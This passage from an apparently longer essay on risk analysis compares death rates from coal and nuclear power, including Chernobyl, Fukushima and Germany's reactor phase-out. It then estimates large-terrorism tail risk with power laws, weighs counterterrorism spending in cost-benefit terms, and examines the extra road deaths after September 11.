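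After adjusting for differences between people and places, Henneman and colleagues found that each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic meter of air was associated with a death rate about 1.25% higher. Some ZIP codes had more than four micrograms in the early years of the study. At four micrograms, the death rate would be 1.0125^4 ≈ 1.05 times the rate in air free of coal particles, so coal would account for nearly 5% of deaths. By adding up these excess deaths, they attributed 460,000 deaths from 1999 to 2020 to coal plants. The annual toll averaged more than 43,000 until 2007 and had fallen to 1,600 by 2020.

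The total depends heavily on how deadly coal particles are compared with others. Henneman and colleagues estimated that coal particles are about twice as deadly as fine particles in general. The total fell to 240,000 or 200,000 when they instead used two standard estimates for all fine particles, and rose to 790,000 when they corrected their exposures against measured sulfate. An unmeasured factor could also explain the link between coal pollution and deaths if it raised both the death rate and coal exposure by about 12.5%, which is not a very demanding condition. The best evidence against this comes from comparing each ZIP code with itself over time. Death rates fell more in places where coal pollution fell more, and it is harder to think of a hidden factor that would produce that pattern.

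US coal plants generated a little under 2,000 TWh a year in the early period and about 770 TWh in 2020. Dividing the deaths by the output gives roughly 22 deaths per TWh in the early period, which is close to the European rate, and only about 2 in 2020. The true figures are higher, because Medicare records leave out most people under 65. Even so, coal's death rate can change greatly. The Keystone plant in Pennsylvania accounted for about 640 deaths a year before its owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the smoke, and about 80 a year afterwards. An official in a country with dirty coal plants could save many lives by having those plants cleaned up, even if the country built no reactors.

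Coal remains harmful despite the improvement. *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways* estimates that particles from all US electricity generation cause about 10,000 early deaths a year. That figure includes other fuels, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure for deaths from coal among Medicare patients. Even at 2 deaths per TWh, coal's death rate is many times that of nuclear power.

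### Chernobyl, Fukushima and low doses

Nuclear power's death rate depends mostly on two accidents, and estimates for the first, Chernobyl, vary widely. The 1986 explosion in Soviet Ukraine killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within a few months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among about 600,000 of the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (2006), which Green members of the European Parliament commissioned, projected 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

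Much of the spread comes from a single assumption. Studies of people who received large doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, show that radiation causes cancer. Most people in Europe received only tiny doses from Chernobyl, and no study could detect the effect of each. Regulators generally assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and never quite reaches zero, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. Suppose that 500 million people each receive an extra 0.5 millisieverts, less than three months of natural background radiation. At a standard risk of 5% per sievert, the model predicts:

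500,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 12,500 deaths

If doses that small are harmless, the death toll is zero. Waiting won't settle the matter, because more than 100 million of those people will die of cancer anyway, and 12,500 extra deaths would be too few to detect among them. For this reason, the UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to project a death toll for populations with such low doses.

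It would be unfair to dismiss these deaths as speculation while accepting every death attributed to coal, because Henneman and colleagues also assumed that no level of coal pollution is safe. But they had records of deaths at the exposures they were studying, so they extrapolated much less. An analyst can apply the no-threshold assumption to both fuels and see whether the ranking stays the same.

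At Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors in 2011, the evacuation killed more people than the radiation is likely to. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. Fukushima Prefecture later counted about 2,300 deaths from the strain of displacement, though some of those people had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors. Whether or not the evacuation should have been smaller, deaths from evacuations belong in the count for nuclear power as long as governments respond to meltdowns this way.

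The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh since the 1950s. If Chernobyl killed 4,000 people and Fukushima 2,300, the two accidents caused 0.06 deaths per TWh. If Chernobyl killed 60,000, the rate is 0.6. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors put Chernobyl's toll at 985,000. Reviewers attacked this figure because the book attributed general rises in mortality to radiation. Even that toll would give about 10 deaths per TWh, less than half the usual rate for coal. Disputes about low doses can therefore change the nuclear rate by a factor of more than a hundred without raising it to the European rate for coal, although the highest figure would exceed the US coal rate for 2020.

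### What happened when reactors closed

A difference in death rates matters to a decision only if one fuel replaces the other. *Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions from historical and projected nuclear power* estimated that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009, but it assumed that coal and gas would otherwise have produced all of the reactors' electricity. Studies of actual reactor closures can show which sources replace the lost electricity.

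In *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, a working paper published in revised form in 2017, Severnini (2014) studied the shutdown of two nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, in 1985. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, closed them after inspections that had become stricter following Three Mile Island. Severnini compared the 18 months before the shutdown with the 18 months after it and found that coal plants replaced the lost output about one for one. The Paradise plant in Kentucky generated about a quarter of the replacement power. Average birth weight in the surrounding county, which had been nearly 3,270 grams, fell by about 134 grams relative to counties whose coal plants had not increased their output.

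This is good evidence that coal can replace nuclear power quickly, but weaker evidence about health. Severnini found no clear effect near the Cumberland plant, where particle levels rose by a similar amount from a lower starting point. He interprets the difference as a sign that particles harm infants only above a certain concentration, but with only one county on each side of that threshold, something else about Paradise could explain the difference. The implied effect per microgram is also at least twice what other studies had found. Severnini called the result "really, really surprising" in Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

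The Tennessee case is also a poor example of panic. Inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984. At Sequoyah, an outside review concluded that operators could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident. Closing a plant in that condition may be right even when the replacement power is dirty. Browns Ferry and Sequoyah later reopened, so the shutdown was closer to a long repair than to a rejection of nuclear power.

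Germany is a better test. In 2010 the government extended the lives of its seventeen reactors, but it suspended the extension within days of Fukushima and had closed eight of them for good by the summer of 2011. Two more had closed by the end of 2017, and the last three went offline in 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effect up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

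The closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Jarvis and colleagues converted the extra fuel into emissions, then used existing estimates of the harm from large European coal plants to calculate more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Hard coal accounted for about 80% of these deaths, or about 31 for each extra TWh of coal power, which is reasonably close to Markandya and Wilkinson's rate.

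A second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At the study's value of $7.9 million per death, this implies about 540 deaths a year, so the true toll could be half the headline figure of 1,100. The version published in 2022 also has a lower total social cost for the phase-out, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, compared with about $12 billion in the working paper.

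The deeper weakness is that nobody can observe a Germany that kept its reactors. *Nuclear phase-out*, a 2025 paper on carbon emissions, notes that research on the German case relies mainly on simulation. Germany also raised its target for renewable electricity after deciding on the closures. If the closures led to more wind and solar farms, clean power replaced some of the lost nuclear power, and a simple comparison would overstate how much coal power the phase-out caused. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that the finding holds when the model allows for faster growth in renewables.

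Other simulations show how much the death toll depends on what replaces nuclear power. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that supports nuclear power, attributes about 24,000 early deaths to the extra coal that Germany burned. In the United States, closing every reactor would cause about 5,200 pollution deaths in a year, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. US reactors produce about 800 TWh a year, so this comes to 6 or 7 deaths per TWh, about a third of the German figure. Gas would replace much of the lost nuclear power in the US, and the remaining coal plants there are cleaner than they used to be.

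Closing reactors can also cause deaths by raising electricity prices. After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down its reactors, and its power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuel. Prices rose more in regions where the companies had relied more on reactors. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these differences to estimate how price affected electricity use, and how lower use affected deaths at different temperatures. They found that people used less electricity when prices rose, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

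Their 2019 draft estimated that higher electricity prices caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have a little over a quarter of Japan's population. The same rate across the whole country would mean about 4,500 deaths, more than the evacuation and projected radiation deaths combined. But the government also urged people to save electricity after the disaster, which could have made homes colder even if prices had not risen. Helping poor and elderly households with their heating bills might also have prevented many of the deaths from higher prices, even with the reactors closed.

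The largest claimed loss of life comes from not building nuclear plants. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang compare nuclear construction across countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They find that construction fell sharply after the accident, mainly in democracies, and that older and dirtier power sources stayed in use as a result. They estimate that the decline led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

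These figures depend on a long chain of assumptions about how many reactors went unbuilt, how much extra coal was burned instead, how much dirtier the air became, and how much this shortened lives. They also depend on Chernobyl having caused changes that may have had other causes, such as the sharp fall in oil and gas prices that same year. The American part is especially doubtful because US utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so Chernobyl can't have started the industry's decline there, though it may have prevented a recovery.

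### Larger accidents and other costs

Nuclear reactors have a low death rate so far, but the record may be too short to reflect the risk of rare, severe accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, estimates the dollar cost of past nuclear accidents and incidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Because the costs have such a heavy tail, one accident worse than any so far could cost more than all the previous ones together. The study estimates that if reactors stayed as they were before Fukushima, there would be a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

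Germany's decision looks poor even at the pessimistic end of that range. An even chance of such an accident in 60 years means about 1.2% a year for the world's 400 or so reactors, and about 1 in 3,500 a year for the ten that Germany had closed by 2017. If each year of closure causes 1,100 deaths, an accident would have to kill nearly 4 million people (1,100 × 3,500) for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they cause. Even if the closures caused only half as many deaths and German reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, the accident would have to kill about 190,000 people, more than three times the top of the range in *The Other Report on Chernobyl*.

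Deaths are only part of the loss. Soviet and later authorities moved some 350,000 people away from the area around Chernobyl, and Fukushima displaced about 150,000. A death count includes any deaths caused by the evacuations, but not the loss of the towns themselves. Money measures that loss better, though still crudely. Jarvis and colleagues cite a cost for Fukushima of $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 3,500 each year, the higher figure gives an expected cost of about $214 million a year. For an accident ten times as costly, the expected cost would be about $2.1 billion a year, which is still below the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost.

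The main objection to this arithmetic is that the average cost of a large accident may be far more than ten times that of Fukushima. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimate a tail so heavy that the average has no finite value unless something limits the damage. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, so there must be a limit, but it could be high. During the Fukushima crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometers away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave. Someone who thinks such an accident was a real possibility in Germany has an argument for closing the reactors, provided they can say how likely it was.

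Accident data also leave out war and weapons. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022, which nobody could have predicted from records of equipment failures. The technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel can also help a country build bombs. If a new nuclear program added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a war that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 deaths a year, about as many as Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the German phase-out. For a country starting its first program, this risk could easily decide the question. It matters much less in Germany, because the country had run reactors under international inspection for decades and closing them did little to remove its nuclear know-how.

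### Where fear explains the choice

Even people who feel no dread can have good reasons not to build a reactor. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original budget. Fear contributed to high costs by leading to stricter regulations after Three Mile Island, but unfinished designs, poor management and the main contractor's bankruptcy also caused problems at Vogtle. A planner can therefore choose wind and solar over a similar project without misjudging nuclear safety. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* argues that, for both health and the climate, choosing between nuclear and renewables matters less than giving up fossil fuels.

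Closing a working reactor is different because its owners have already paid to build it. Jarvis and colleagues assume that German reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, less than plants that burn fossil fuel. Germany was also adding wind and solar power quickly, and could have used it to replace coal plants first and reactors later. Supporters of the phase-out therefore have to explain why the reactors should have closed before the coal plants, and the safety of renewables doesn't explain this.

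The timing suggests that fear strongly influenced the decision to close the reactors. Nothing about Germany's reactors changed in March 2011. It was still reasonable to raise estimates of the danger after a meltdown in a rich and technically advanced country, and the government's first step, taking the older reactors offline for tests, fits that reasoning. But even a tenfold increase in the estimated risk would not have justified closing reactors for good while coal plants kept running.

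That is strong evidence that the decision was bad, but it doesn't quite prove that its supporters were biased. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that many may not have known its costs and benefits, and notes that the anti-nuclear movement dates to the 1970s, so some people had settled convictions long before Fukushima. Pollsters could find out more by telling people about the deaths from coal, including the range of estimates, and then asking which plants should have closed first. Anyone who still chose the reactors would need to explain why avoiding a possible accident matters more than preventing 500 to 1,100 deaths a year.

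## Estimating rare large losses from terrorism and comparing them with road deaths

People who think the public fears the wrong things often compare terrorism with road crashes. Crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Terrorists killed 5,582 people that year, in 2,944 incidents, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Road deaths outnumbered terrorism deaths by about 208 to 1.

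The gap is even wider in rich countries. Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025. That year, an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads alone, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. That is about 3,050 deaths a month, slightly more than in the attacks of September 11, 2001.

One year's count of road deaths is a good guide to the expected loss because it adds up a huge number of small, separate crashes. The US total has changed by less than 7% a year since 2022. Deaths from terrorism vary more. They fell by 28% worldwide in 2025, and the American toll in 2001 was many times that of any other year. An average over years without a large attack could therefore be far too low.

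### What a quiet record can show

Hazard B, the imaginary disaster that kills a million people, will probably not strike in any given fifty years, so a clean record says little about it. Suppose an official thinks that B's true annual probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of fifty years without a disaster is 95.1% at the higher figure and 99.5% at the lower one. After such a run, Bayes' rule gives the higher figure a probability of:

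0.951 / (0.951 + 0.995) = 0.49

Fifty years without a disaster have lowered the official's confidence in the higher probability only from 50% to 49%, although B's expected loss is ten times as large if that probability is correct. A quiet record does rule out high probabilities. If disaster had a 6% chance each year, fifty quiet years would be less than 5% likely. But a probability just under 6% would still mean nearly 60,000 expected deaths a year from B.

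Terrorism is easier to study than Hazard B because there have been thousands of smaller attacks. If large and small attacks follow a common pattern, statisticians can use the small ones to estimate the chance of a large one.

### How a heavy tail works

The pattern that researchers most often fit to such data is a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α), and the exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. The share of events that reach at least size x is then:

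(x / minimum size)^(1−α)

With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times (10^1.4) rarer than attacks that kill at least 10. Frequency therefore falls faster than deaths rise, and each tenfold increase in size adds less to the expected total than the one before. With an exponent of exactly 2, attacks ten times as large are only ten times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and the mean is infinite because the distribution has no upper limit. With an exponent below 2, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before.

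When the exponent is above 2, the mean is finite, and the largest fraction p of events accounts for this share of the expected deaths:

p^((α−2)/(α−1))

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives a formula for the share of wealth held by the richest people. An exponent of 2.1 implies that the richest 20% own about 86% of the wealth. The table uses the same formula for attacks that kill at least 10 people.

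| Exponent α | How much rarer attacks ten times as large are | Mean deaths per attack | Share of expected deaths from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100 times | 20 | 10% |
| 2.4 | 25 times | 35 | 27% |
| 2.1 | 13 times | 110 | 66% |
| 2.0 or less | 10 times or less | Infinite | Essentially all |

Small changes in the exponent matter a great deal near 2, because the mean is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. When the mean is infinite, the average of past events never settles down, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. The number of people alive limits the deaths any real hazard can cause, so its true mean is finite, but that mean may depend mostly on events that nobody has seen.

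### The odds of an attack as large as September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to ask whether September 11 was a freak event. Their database listed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, recorded as killing 2,749 people, so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500.

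They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to the sampled attacks that killed at least 10 people. They used this curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack in forty years would kill 2,749 people or more. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the estimates. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which attacks happened to occur. Because several curves fit the data about equally well, they reported each one separately.

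| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

A short calculation gives a result close to the estimate in the first row. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, and the exponent is 2.4. The chance that a given attack reaches 2,749 deaths is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, this gives a 32% chance of at least one attack that large.

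So the attack was surprising but well within what the earlier pattern allowed. An analyst in 2000 could have seen from the available data that an attack might kill thousands, even though none had. Clauset and Woodard found a similar risk when they used only attacks from before 1998.

However, the range of 11% to 35% understates the uncertainty. A second database, which used a broader definition of terrorism, gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in developed countries, the estimate was 3% or 23%, depending on where the tail was assumed to begin. American or European officials would probably care most about that estimate, but it varies too much to be of much use.

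The method also treats all attacks as independent draws from a single worldwide process that doesn't change over time. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption when the study appeared. The assumption matters because the forecasts depend heavily on how often attacks occur. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as large if the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4% to 12% if it had 400. No attack that large occurred, but this is poor evidence about the method because it is consistent with either forecast.

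A heavy tail makes past counts less reliable, but allowing for it still leaves estimated terrorism deaths far below road deaths. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill more than 500 people account for about 21% of the expected deaths from all attacks that kill at least 10, since (500/10)^(−0.4) is 0.21. If a record contains no attack that large, the estimate should therefore be about a quarter higher than the recorded total. To match road deaths, it would have to be about 200 times the recorded total.

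The study's least favorable figure is for international attacks, in which the attackers and targets came from different countries. Their exponent was about 1.93, which implies an infinite mean, but capping the deaths from any one attack at the world's population reduces the mean to about 50. If all 2,944 incidents in 2025 had been draws from this distribution, the expected toll would have been about 150,000 deaths that year, about an eighth of the toll on the roads. For terrorism to kill more people than road crashes, attacks would have to become far more common, or attackers would need weapons unlike those in the data.

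### Hazards that multiply

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks it is a mistake to make such comparisons at all. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he discusses people who called worrying about Ebola foolish because it killed only two Americans in 2016, far fewer than diabetes. He asks readers to imagine a report that two billion people have died suddenly. Ebola would be a much more likely cause than diabetes or smoking.

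Taleb's argument depends on how deaths add up. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which he wrote with several colleagues, illustrates this with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Similarly, a thin-tailed hazard causes harm through many events, each a small part of the total, while a single event can account for most of the harm from a heavy-tailed hazard.

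Epidemics have heavy tails because infections multiply. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth generation. If each infects two and a half, it leads to about 9,500. Increasing the rate of spread by a quarter therefore produces more than nine times as many cases, while a quarter more crashes would cause only about a quarter more road deaths. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, John Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that in many badly hit places the average daily risk to people under 65 was about the same as the risk of a daily drive to work. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) reply in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that even if this was correct for each person, the two risks differ greatly for a whole society, because a car crash doesn't make other crashes more likely.

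The historical evidence for epidemics is fairly strong. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The paper's tail estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6 as defined here (Taleb's papers define α so that it is lower by one). With that exponent, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare.

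The estimate is less secure than they suggest, because it relies on the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. Its standard error is large enough that an exponent above 2, which would give a finite mean, is quite possible. When they took into account that an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, the mean for those large epidemics rose from 13.9 million to 20.1 million. This is a big correction, but it hardly makes averages meaningless. Still, any finite estimate from so few events is very uncertain, and it could be far too low.

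Covid-19 supports the argument. Someone comparing death tolls in the 2010s would have found that road crashes killed far more people than new epidemics did. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, as many as road crashes cause in about thirteen years.

Conventional terrorism doesn't multiply in this way, because the number of people a bomb can kill is limited by how many are within its reach. In an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, Taleb said that knowledge of a physical process can rule out a heavy tail, and gave contagion as a process without such a limit. The objection to averages therefore applies to terrorism only if attacks can grow without practical limit. On September 11, hijackers killed thousands by flying airliners into buildings that held many thousands of people, but this doesn't show that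 attacks can kill millions.

A contagious biological weapon would spread beyond its first victims, and a nuclear attack would be far larger than any on record. An attack can also start a war. An official worried about these possibilities has good reason to distrust the historical average. But power laws fitted to bombings and shootings are little help in estimating these risks, and Clauset and Woodard found almost no record of mass killing with chemical or biological weapons. The case for guarding against such attacks has to rest on knowledge of the weapons and of the people who might want them.

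Taleb and his colleagues limit their argument to a small class of hazards that multiply and threaten whole societies. They ask why people who object to the cost of controlling epidemics don't first question the trillions the United States has spent on weapons against uncertain threats.

### What counterterrorism has to prevent

A government can partly avoid the difficulty of estimating rare large losses by asking how much harm its security spending would have to prevent to justify its cost. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have applied this approach to American spending since 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) argue that officials have a duty to tell the public that the risk is limited and to consider what else the money could buy.

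Their method, as they explain in an article for Slate, is a break-even analysis. The analyst doesn't try to predict how many attacks will happen. Instead, the calculation starts from the cost of a measure and works back to the number of attacks that would justify it. For a single measure, the break-even probability is:

annual cost / (loss from one attack × share of the risk that the measure removes)

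The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) has figures for a simple case. The US government spent $72 billion on domestic counterterrorism in 2016, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security valued a saved life at about $15 million. If the only benefit is lives saved, the spending breaks even at:

$72 billion / $15 million = 4,800 deaths prevented a year

That is equivalent to stopping an attack on the scale of September 11 about every seven and a half months. Since the attacks, Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart did a similar calculation for the $75 billion increase in yearly spending by 2009, using smaller attacks. They conclude that the extra spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day that would otherwise have succeeded, each like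 the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010.

Such totals can't show which parts of the budget are worth keeping, so it is more useful to compare two measures against hijackers. After 2001, airlines fitted hardened cockpit doors, and the government greatly expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose armed officers travel among the passengers. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes Stewart and Mueller's estimates that the doors cost $40 million a year and remove 16.67% of the risk, while the marshals cost $900 million and remove 1.67%.

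Suppose that hijackers would otherwise kill 300 people a year, the equivalent of one September 11 every ten years. The cost of each life saved is then:

Cockpit doors: $40 million / (300 × 0.1667) = $800,000

Air marshals: $900 million / (300 × 0.0167) = $180 million

American regulators usually aim to spend between $1 million and $10 million per life saved, according to Stewart and Mueller, so only the doors are worth the money. If hijackers would otherwise kill only 30 people a year, the cost per life saved rises tenfold for both measures, but the doors still meet that standard. The marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved whatever the number of deaths, so the doors are the better first purchase however likely a hijacking is. At $10 million per life, the marshals' budget could save 90 lives a year elsewhere, perhaps on the roads, instead of five.

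The weak point is the two percentages, which are judgments because hijackings are too rare to measure how much doors or marshals reduce them. Doors plausibly do more, since every airliner has one and marshals are on only a small proportion of flights. The same researchers put the marshals' effect even lower in a later book, at 0.2%, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University.

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) also examined a cheaper combination of measures. It would cut the marshals' budget by 75%, to $300 million, double a $22 million program that arms pilots, and spend $13.5 million a year on a second barrier to protect the cockpit when its door is open. These changes would save about $860 million a year, so someone who takes the threat of hijacking seriously could still favor having far fewer marshals.

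### Attacks that never happened

Supporters of the spending can fairly reply that seven deaths a year is the toll with the security in place. If the police and intelligence agencies stopped many plots, the low number is a sign of success. Clauset and Woodard's estimates have the same limitation, because the database lists only attacks that took place despite the precautions of the time.

The break-even method partly addresses this objection, since it counts the deaths that would have happened without the spending. The whole budget would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to break even. Between 1970 and 2001, when security was much lighter, terrorists killed roughly 100 people a year in the United States, even with September 11 included. The threat might have grown after 2001, but it would have had to grow almost fiftyfold to reach 4,800 deaths a year.

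Security can also deter attacks, and deterred attacks never appear in a list of foiled plots. Because hijackers can't tell which flights carry air marshals, the marshals may protect even flights they don't board. But to bring their cost down to $10 million per life saved, they would have to prevent 90 of the 300 expected deaths. That is a 30% reduction in risk, about 18 times Stewart and Mueller's estimate, and cockpit doors have already made hijacking much harder. Some of the people marshals deter will probably attack a train or a concert instead, so the benefit to the country is smaller than the benefit to airlines.

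The strongest objection to counting only lives is that terrorism also does economic and political damage. At $15 million per life, 3,000 deaths come to $45 billion, and marshals would be worth their cost only if there were more than one such attack a year. If an attack costs $200 billion in total, they break even at one attack about every four years, and if it costs $2 trillion, at one every 37 years. The doors break even at one attack about every 190 years, even if only the deaths are counted.

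Whether a loss of $2 trillion is realistic depends on what belongs in the total. It should include destroyed buildings, lost business, and the harm done when passengers avoid airlines, including the deaths of some who drive instead. Taleb and his co-authors point out that airlines have a commercial reason to spend heavily on preventing crashes, since frightened customers would go elsewhere. But a total in the trillions has to include wars and other policies that a government chose in response. As with Three Mile Island, counting those costs means using the results of an overreaction to justify it.

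Mueller and Stewart doubt that the economic shock would be as bad a second time, according to Nieman Watchdog. They also argue that voters have often accepted a restrained response, and that avoiding overreaction is the cheapest counterterrorism measure. This is sensible, but a minister can't count on the next government to follow their advice. If leaders are likely to overreact to an attack, preventing it is worth more, even to someone who thinks the reaction would be foolish.

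Catastrophe aversion would raise the value of prevention further. None of these adjustments changes the ranking of doors and marshals, because they multiply the benefits of both by the same factor.

The possibility of a much larger attack could change whether the whole budget is justified. If a nuclear bomb killed 100,000 people, the deaths alone would come to $1.5 trillion at the same value per life. The $72 billion would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by about 5 percentage points, or by 0.5 points if the bomb killed a million. We can't tell from past attacks whether the chance is anywhere near high enough for that. Estimating it requires knowing how well governments guard enriched uranium and plutonium, and how hard it would be for a terrorist group to build a bomb with them. If the risk looks worrying, additional money should go to guarding those materials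 rather than to air marshals, who can't stop a bomb carried by truck.

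## Deaths caused by avoiding a dreaded risk

A terrorist attack can also kill people who were nowhere near it, because a long drive is far more dangerous than the flight that a frightened traveler avoids. Risk substitution can also happen on the scale of a country, as when Germany burned coal in place of nuclear power. To show that it has cost lives, researchers have to establish four things:

1. People avoided the activity they feared.
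2. They did something else instead.
3. The replacement was more dangerous.
4. The extra deaths came from the switch, not from something else that happened at the same time.

The best-known case is travel in the United States after September 11, 2001. Americans flew less. Gigerenzer reports that airline passenger miles were 20% lower that October than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. But researchers disagree about how many more people died on the roads, and why.

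### Counting the extra road deaths

According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) found 353 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000. That exceeds the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Sivak and Flannagan's *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* (2004) estimated 1,018 additional road deaths in the same three months. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon's *Driving fatalities after 9/11* estimated 344 a month, using a statistical model that allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. Gigerenzer's 2006 paper extended his count to a full year.

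| Estimate | Period | Baseline | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer (2004) | October to December 2001 | Average of the same months, 1996–2000 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October to December 2001 | Trend from 2000 to 2001 in January to August | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 | Statistical model | 344 a month |
| Gigerenzer (2006) | October 2001 to September 2002 | Average for 1996–2000, plus nine crashes a month | 1,595 |

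The number of deaths is on record, but the three-month estimates differ because they use different baselines for how many people would have died anyway. Sivak and Flannagan's estimate is 665 higher than Gigerenzer's, so their baseline must have been about 220 deaths a month lower, at a time when about 3,000 people a month were dying on US roads. Neither baseline is obviously right, because a five-year average obscures recent changes, and one unusual year can look like a lasting change in a trend based on only two.

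Gigerenzer based his estimate for the full year on 1,505 extra fatal crashes, at 1.06 deaths per crash. The extra crashes averaged about 125 a month, not much more than the largest departures from the average in the previous five years, which were typically about 115. The stronger evidence is that all twelve months were above the baseline and that crashes then returned to normal.

### Fear, stress or extra miles

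A reply to Gigerenzer, subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, objects that he drew conclusions about individuals from national totals. Flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but the people who died may not have been the ones who stopped flying. Settling this would require examining the individual deaths, because even a firm count of extra deaths would not show whether the victims had given up flying.

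Gigerenzer's evidence that Americans switched from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks is the timing and location of the extra driving. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than a year earlier. This year-over-year increase rose to about 3% in the twelve months after the attacks, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstates, where people make long trips, it rose from 1% to 5.2% in the first three months.

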